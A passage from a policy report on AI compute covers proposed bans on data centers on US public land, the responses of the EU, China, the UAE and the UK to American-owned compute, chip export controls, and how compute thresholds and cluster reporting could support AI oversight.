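Democrats have proposed both bans and narrower rules. In July, Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced a bill to prohibit AI data centers on all federally managed land, but it had no chance in a Republican House. In mid-November, Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon filed one that covers only land managed by the Interior Department and the Forest Service, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. Dexter's bill would stop the BLM proposals but would not affect the Energy Department's four sites or the military bases.

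A third bill, the Public Lands Accountability Act from Representative Dina Titus of Nevada, would bar agencies from converting an existing right-of-way into a data center without a new environmental review. BLM did this at Boulder City. Titus does not want a complete ban and has suggested that military installations or the former nuclear test site in Nevada would suit data centers better than land next to a town. A coalition of 115 conservation, community and faith groups has asked for a moratorium on data centers on all public land until the government has a policy.

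Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and two critics of the land proposals, Representative Jared Huffman and Senator Martin Heinrich, are in line to lead the natural resources committees. A ban is still unlikely to become law while Trump is president. He strongly supports building on federal land and could veto the bill, and an override needs two thirds of each chamber. More realistic options are hearings and demands for BLM's records, which the committees can start without the president's signature, and conditions attached to spending bills.

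Opponents also face the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, the same one that protects ratepayers. While the Senate was still debating the bill, Solis reported in *Citing data center, tribal sovereignty fears, Nevadans push back against Trump-backed permit* that it would allow lighter environmental studies, limit judges' power to halt construction on public land and stop later administrations from revoking permits. Heinrich, who sponsored the law, may therefore lead the Senate's scrutiny of approvals that it makes harder to undo.

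The Interior Department's new five-year plan includes selling or transferring some public land, though it is unclear whether companies could buy it. The proposed bans apply only to federal property, so they would not cover land that had been sold. Sold land would also generally be subject to local zoning and property taxes, so a developer who bought a site to avoid a ban would still need the county's permission.

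## How do other countries respond to compute held by American companies?

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and most of it is in the United States. In response, China is replacing American chips with its own, and the European Union plans to buy computing time from new European sites. The Gulf states are hosting campuses for American companies, and the United Kingdom is offering them land and power.

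| | Aim | Main instrument | Money | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | compute run in Europe | public purchase of computing time | €30 billion planned, about €1 billion of EU money firm | tender open, no winners yet |
| China | independence from American chips | domestic chips, state-planned data center regions | $12 billion of Huawei AI chip sales expected in 2026 | 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger site |
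| United Arab Emirates | a regional AI hub | state-backed campus under US export rules | about $38 billion for the first gigawatt | first 200 megawatts due in December |
| United Kingdom | investment by American companies | planning zones and cheaper power | mostly the companies' own | zones chosen from 2025 onward |

### Where the compute is

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the US share of the world's data center computing power at about 75 percent, though the US has only about 45 percent of data center facilities.

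Nobody has published a comparable figure for the compute that American companies own abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks which companies own the chips but leaves the chips' location for later work. US hyperscalers commonly build in other countries. Microsoft alone had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) by November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a separate projection by the research firm IDC that China would have 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, which is also about 1 million H100e. An exaflop is 10^18 calculations per second, here at 16-bit precision, and an H100 does about 10^15 per second.

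Tao also cites an older Epoch AI estimate that put China's share at 15 percent and the United States' at 70 percent. China's share has been falling, but probably not that fast, so the two estimates likely cover different sets of machines.

### What the United States restricts

All four responses depend on American export law. The US Commerce Department requires a license to export the most advanced AI chips. The requirement formally applies worldwide, but the department enforces it only for certain groups of countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The department also enforces it against companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

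US rules on chip exports have changed several times since January 2025, when the Biden administration published a "diffusion rule" that would have capped the chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and began negotiating country by country. Soliman (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*.

The department also tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. On December 8, 2025, the department approved selling China the H200, which was generally more capable than Huawei's best chip at the time. Exporters have been able to apply since January 2026. They must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит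 санкции США через облака* (2026).

The first of those conditions is industrial policy as much as security policy, because it gives American buyers priority for a scarce product. The Gulf deals work in a similar way. Fortune reports that the UAE's access to chips is tied to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, more than two and a half times its annual GDP.

US export controls have helped keep China's share of compute small, but they have also given Huawei a protected market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company's share of the Chinese market is zero (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). Supporters of looser rules can argue that the sales Nvidia loses in China help fund a competitor.

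So far Huawei has not come close to replacing what China lost. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

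That makes the H200 decision important. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 3 million would also provide three times the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about six and a half months. The IFP attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. American export controls may limit how many people China can serve with AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

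### Huawei's Horinger site

The best public evidence on Chinese AI data centers comes from Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei is building one of the country's largest. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7 percent as much compute as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

The analysts first used satellite images to work out which buildings were running, looking for finished structures, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored streaks on the fans. Moving blades leave these streaks because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Building 1 was running by June 2025, Building 4 by May 2026 and Building 5 by August, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

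They then measured the cooling equipment to estimate electrical power, as at the American sites. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives 286 megawatts for the three running buildings and a fourth that is nearly ready. According to one report, only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are in use, which lowers the figure to about 216 megawatts, 170 of them already running. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate is plausible.

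To convert power capacity into computing capacity, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent in computing power to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

The comparison with Colossus 2 used that site's August capacity:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2, August 2026 | Horinger as a share |
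|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |

Huawei's less efficient chips explain only part of the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2, because Horinger also draws much less power. A shortage of chips probably accounts for much of that difference, since the substation has spare capacity and a quarter of the racks are empty. Epoch AI's power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, but an error of that size would still leave Horinger at about a tenth of Colossus 2.

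Colossus 2 has since grown, which cuts Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about 3 percent of its forecast for Meta's Hyperion at that time. One unconfirmed report describes a second phase of up to 50 buildings.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Epoch AI's figure of 5 percent for China's share of world compute leaves out chips that reached the country in breach of export controls, and analysts disagree about how many there are. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s arrived over two years, which would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent.

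Smuggling could therefore have more than doubled China's compute and still left China far below the 71 percent that the five US hyperscalers own. Both sides of the dispute can be right if one is asking how much smuggling helps Chinese developers and the other is asking whether it threatens the American lead.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Export controls restrict the sale of chips but generally allow companies that can't buy them to use them remotely through foreign clouds. Including rented and smuggled chips, the IFP puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Foreign clouds account for 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. American companies designed about 65 percent of the chips behind the 2027 total, so China would still depend heavily on American designs.

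The IFP wants tighter limits on offshore clouds as well as on smuggling and legal sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The case for allowing rentals is that, unlike smuggled chips, rented chips stay outside China, and their owner earns money from them and can cut off the customer.

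### The Gulf: American chips on local land

The UAE wants to become the place from which American companies serve the Middle East, Africa and much of Asia. It plans a 5-gigawatt site of about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi, called the UAE-US AI Campus. News reports often confuse this site with Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, which the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

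Only the first 200 megawatts are close to opening. In August the builder, Khazna Data Centers, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, that installation was under way inside, and that it expected to hand over capacity this year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction on November 18, with no power in use, and forecast that both buildings would be running in December. That forecast is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

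Electricity is the UAE's main attraction. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that a gigawatt of data centers at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers did in 2025. The full campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. To meet the demand, state-backed companies are building solar plants with batteries that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size. They plan the power stations, the power lines and much of the demand together, so developers don't have to wait in a queue as they would in PJM's region.

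The campus is also within range of Iranian missiles. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the UAE is now replacing the single 5-gigawatt campus with a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan. Splitting the campus would raise its cost, because each site needs its own grid connection and cooling, and it could slow large training runs.

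Chip deliveries began with American buyers. In October 2025 the United States approved several billion dollars of Nvidia exports for use in the UAE by customers such as Oracle (Bloomberg, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, 2025). A month later, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, each company's allowance is nearly 90,000 H100e, more than Huawei has at Horinger.

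Since July 10, 2026, approved organizations in the UAE have been able to receive advanced chips without individual licenses. They include the UAE's government agencies and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42, the only Emirati companies on the list, have temporary approval and must become "U.S. companies" or apply again by April 6, 2027.

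The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, but it would need American permission to rent them to an Emirati bank.

### The European Union's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centers for startups, universities, industry and public bodies. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three at least 100,000. Private or mixed consortia will build the centers, and the EU's supercomputing agency, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and several member states will buy computing time from them. The EU does not plan to own the centers (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)).

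The headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion to come from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further money from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

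Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on November 12, with awards in early 2027 and the first sites running within 18 months of signing (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). In November EuroHPC extended the deadline, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists December 3 and February 4. The gigafactories are therefore unlikely to run before the second half of 2028.

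The whole European program, about $34 billion over several years, equals about ten weeks of Microsoft's $170 billion capital budget for 2026. The €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed equals two and a half days of that budget.

The funding also looks too small for what the EU is asking for. Seven sites of the minimum size would hold 600,000 chips. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene works out at about $78,000 per GPU, including the building, and at that price 600,000 would cost $47 billion. The winning consortia will have to invest more than the minimum, find cheaper chips or build fewer sites. With chips like Abilene's, the seven sites together would have about 1.5 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 has today.

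In November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed a much larger goal of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. At the end of 2025, 15 percent of the world's AI compute was 3 million H100e. The world total roughly tripled in 2025. Even if it only doubled in each of the next four years, 15 percent would be 48 million H100e by the start of 2030, more than 30 times the capacity of the planned gigafactories. Europe could come closer to the goal by counting data centers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own in Europe, but the target would then include compute that Europe doesn't control.

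### The British offer

The United Kingdom has made less effort to replace American companies. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, where data centers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, and chose Culham in Oxfordshire for the first. It later added cheaper electricity for zones in Scotland and northern England. In September 2025, Microsoft pledged to spend $30 billion in the country by 2028, half of it capital expenditure.

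Half of the pledge is $15 billion over four years, less than a tenth of Microsoft's capital spending for 2026. This policy costs the British government far less than gigafactories would and can bring compute into the country sooner. It also makes the country more dependent on American cloud companies while the British competition authority is considering special rules for two of them.

### What makes compute sovereign

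Governments often describe these programs as a way to get "sovereign compute". The term can mean that the servers are in the country, that a local company owns the chips, or that the operator is subject only to local law. A country can host servers even if a foreign company owns the chips and the operator is also subject to foreign law.

Because Microsoft's data center in Middenmeer is in the Netherlands, Dutch authorities decide on permits and can inspect the building, and EU data protection law applies. But Microsoft owns the hardware and decides which customers get capacity when it is scarce. DW (2026) uses a photograph of the data center to illustrate the EU's dependence on American firms for computing.

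Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can require an American provider such as Microsoft to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French public data would never go to the US government without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

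| Site | Where the servers are | Who owns the chips | How American law reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Middenmeer | Netherlands | Microsoft | directly, through the operator |
| EU gigafactory | EU | the winning consortium | through export rules on new chips |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 (likely) | through export rules on chips and their users |
| Huawei, Horinger | China | Huawei | through export rules that cut off American chips |

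A gigafactory with a European operator would provide most of what Middenmeer lacks, but it would still depend on the United States for hardware. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. The worldwide license requirement for top chips remains in US regulations, so the Commerce Department could start enforcing it against Europe without writing a new rule. Chips already in place would keep running, but they would soon fall behind newer ones.

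Horinger is the only site in the table with local servers, a local owner and locally designed chips, and it has less than a tenth of the compute of the largest American site. European governments could not easily do the same, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Contracts that guarantee computing time during a shortage may be their most useful protection, and the gigafactory program would provide that guarantee if the consortia get the chips.

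## What can public authorities see and control?

Most governments cannot afford to own much AI compute, but they can try to oversee AI through the compute that companies own. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, which are easier to find, count and withhold than software. In 2023 the United States began requiring companies to report their largest clusters (groups of chips that work as one system). It dropped the requirement in 2025 and has not replaced it.

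### The case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known version of this argument. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the others at universities and research institutes. They gave four reasons why compute suits regulators:

- Large AI sites are detectable, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power.
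- Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to deliver chips. Nobody can do that with a trained model once it has leaked.
- Chips can be counted, and their speed is known.
- Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

The authors argued that these properties could let governments see who is building advanced AI, steer compute toward uses they favor, and enforce rules against reckless developers. They disagreed among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power.

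Since February 2024, parts of the argument have become stronger and others weaker. Detection is easier because Epoch AI now measures sites from satellite images. Exclusion has partly worked by keeping China's share of compute small, but it has also pushed China to develop its own chips, a risk the paper identified. The paper described the cloud market outside China as mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX now host leading developers too, so a regulator would have to deal with more companies.

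### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on a model's developer, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The developer works out the total itself:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training and half as fast as the 8-bit rate that defines the H100e. A site with one million H100e, about the size of Abilene, could therefore do 10^21 operations per second at full speed. Training runs fall well short of full speed. At an assumed 40 percent, or 4 × 10^20 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. At 20 percent, it would take less than six days.

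| Cluster | H100e | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November 2026 export rule | 750 | about 1 year | about 10.6 years |
| Reporting line in the 2023 US order | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Example site | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days |

When the United States first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no known model had reached it. A month-long run at the example site would now reach about 10^27. The threshold still separates the few companies that train at this scale from everyone else, but it gives an authority very little time to react to a single run.

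### What the laws require

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Commerce Department had not yet finished the detailed rules.

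The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can raise or lower the threshold without a new law.

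California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

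New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The original version covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, but the final version uses California's 10^26 threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York also requires developers to disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and gives a new office in its financial regulator the power to write rules.

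The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures continuously. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

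The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts duties on developers but none on data center owners. An emergency order would go to the developer, although the chip owner is often the company that could switch the machines off. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it. It directs them to take better algorithms into account, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute.

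| Rule | Training threshold | Must owners report clusters? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | 10^26 | yes | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | no | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | no | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | no | starts January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | no | bill |

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic risk, including those of California and New York. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

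The current federal approach is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government review their most capable models shortly before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026).

### What nobody has to report

Since the 2023 order ended, no general US rule has required the owner of a large domestic cluster to tell any authority:

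- how many chips it holds, and of what type
- which companies use them, and how much each one uses
- how much of the work is training and how much is inference
- when a training run passes 10^26 operations
- whether the cluster works together with another site

Some authorities have part of this information. State agencies learn about a site's generators from air permit applications, and utilities know how much power a site requests. In October 2026 PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, opened a registry in which utilities must list their large customers, Fox 32 Chicago reported. PJM defines a large load as 50 megawatts or more at one location. A registry entry can show that a site uses a lot of electricity, but high electricity use alone does not distinguish a data center from a factory.

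The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to fill part of the gap. In March it asked 196 data center companies in three regions to join a voluntary pilot survey that included questions about servers (EIA, 2026). On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of all data centers of 1 megawatt or more, which would have about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are open until January 26. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office argues in its *Letter to EIA re data center transparency* that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand such data from major energy users.

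A House bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version made reporting voluntary. The new bill covers connected groups of buildings, which would stop an owner from splitting a campus to avoid the threshold. The reports would cover pollution and resources but not computing, while the frontier model bills cover models but not the data center sites.

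The best public inventory of large AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit. It generally includes sites that will need at least about 100 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch estimates that it covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch can't compel companies to answer questions, and the satellite images it uses can't show who is using the chips. A government with the same images and the power to demand records could do much better. Malaysia plans to make its data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

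### How concentration helps an inspector

A regulator that could inspect the seven largest owners of AI compute would cover more than three quarters of the hardware. Cloud companies bill customers by the hour for each chip, so they already know how much compute a customer has used. Sastry and colleagues point out that this is enough to rule out some kinds of work, because a customer who has rented 500 chips for a week cannot have trained a frontier model.

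A chip receives only a stream of very simple instructions, so its owner may not know what a tenant is building. The owner can get some clues from network traffic without inspecting the tenant's software. A cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training usually reads data stored nearby. But a tenant could imitate either pattern, and if the owner read the tenant's data directly, that would expose trade secrets and private information. An owner can therefore report the size of a job more reliably than its purpose.

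The United States already has one rule that depends on such checks, which limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a license for chips bound for a foreign data center that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more compute than about 750 H100s provide. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

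Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data center will not provide this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule adds together sites that share work over a network. It exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

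The rule may not survive a court challenge. The department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department can impose all of the rule. The federal government now asks for more information about a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia than about an American company running a million in Texas.

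### How concentration weakens the inspector

Governments depend on the companies they would inspect. Since 2022 the Pentagon has split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into Microsoft's cloud and read the commerce secretary's email. A federal review board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft, but agencies kept using its cloud. A large customer can demand better security, but it can't credibly threaten to leave if it has few alternatives.

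Officials also have an economic reason for caution. According to Mother Jones' *Politicians attack data centers while profiting from their construction* (2026), between 2 and 4 percent of US GDP depends on building data centers. The net contribution is smaller, but a president would still not want construction to stop. In November, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so within days.

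The industry also spends money on politics. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

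Their data center lobby is much smaller. *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had revenue of just over $2.5 million in 2023, more than four times the figure a year earlier. The votes of November 3 showed that the industry has not won public support with its money. The money may have more effect on details that few voters follow, such as whether a bill covers clusters.

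Many officials also own shares in the companies. In November 2026, ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* reported that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses had financial ties to Nvidia, more than 320 to Alphabet and more than 240 to Meta. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's work on AI infrastructure, had between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies. He also met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times in 11 months of 2025.

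Burgum's department denied that investments drive his decisions and said he had met his ethics obligations. He later said his finances were "clean as a whistle" and that he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI (ProPublica). That may well be true of many of them, since the advocacy group Save Our Parks estimated his holdings from the companies' marketing, and many ordinary software firms now advertise AI. Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that the holdings appear to be legal, but some said he should still avoid these decisions because federal ethics rules also cover the appearance of a conflict.

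The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* counted at least 106 members of Congress whose households held AI investments, worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in total. At least 44 of them sit on committees that handle AI-related legislation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, reported household holdings worth between $8.5 million and $38 million.

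The president has similar investments. *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*, by Stockton and Slade, reports that Trump had up to $25 million in companies linked to data center construction or leasing at the end of 2025. Trump says he does not make the trades himself. The article appeared in More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet, but relies on his public disclosures.

These figures show that many officials would lose money if the industry did badly, but not that anyone changed a decision because of it. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed banning data centers within 2,500 feet of homes, although his wife and children reportedly own at least $3.4 million of AI infrastructure stock. Nvidia is also the world's most valuable company, so many investors own some of its shares. Still, the holdings give the public a reason to doubt even sound decisions. Requiring officials to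 sell the shares or stay out of the decision would be a small burden compared with that doubt.

### Where compute stops being a useful measure

Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the requirement for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall to 10^25 in somewhere between seven months and a little over two years. The paper also warns that oversight through compute would become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

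Developers can also add capability without a large training run. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. Distillation from a stronger model can give comparable results for much less compute, and letting a model work longer on each answer improves the results without more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews these routes and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

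A law could also try to count the compute used to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that better algorithms would erode such a limit too, because running a capable model takes less compute over time. The California Legislature acknowledged a related gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

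The best defense of compute thresholds is that they identify the companies likely to reach new capabilities first. Those companies also benefit from better algorithms, so they should usually stay ahead of developers with less compute. A threshold could then give authorities time to study a danger before many others can reproduce it. This works only if authorities learn something useful in that time, and it does little about older capabilities once they have spread.

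The 2023 order counted machines in a single data center, so a company could have stayed below the reporting threshold by splitting a training run across several smaller, connected sites. Microsoft already trains models across sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, though each would have been large enough to report. The November export rule addresses this gap by counting linked data centers together.

Training spread among thousands of small owners would be much harder to regulate. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method that divides training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, and argues that networks of smaller actors could then train capable models. Such networks would have to become competitive with sites where fast cables connect hundreds of thousands of chips. The leading companies are still spending tens of billions of dollars on these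 sites, which suggests they don't expect the sites to lose their advantage soon.

### Registering clusters and checking customers

The simplest remedy is to restore the cluster report. A company would register any site above, say, 100,000 H100e and update the registration when it added chips or connected the site to another one. The paperwork would be modest, since Epoch AI tracks only 99 large AI data centers worldwide, while the energy survey would cover about 1,400 filers.

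Security is a more serious objection than cost. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding this information would be an attractive target for spies, and that staff could take secrets to a competitor. Satellite images already show where the sites are, so the objection is weaker for registering locations than for collecting lists of tenants and training schedules. Congress could let the government publish a site's owner and capacity while keeping the rest confidential.

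Registration would show authorities where the compute is, and customer checks would show them who is using it. Cloud companies could verify each large customer's identity and report any job above a set size. Banks already do something similar with large cash payments. But a dishonest customer can conceal its identity by using a subsidiary, and cloud companies have a financial reason not to investigate high-paying customers closely.

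The investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how slowly such checks can work. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on November 23, 2026, weeks after press reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Lau and colleagues.

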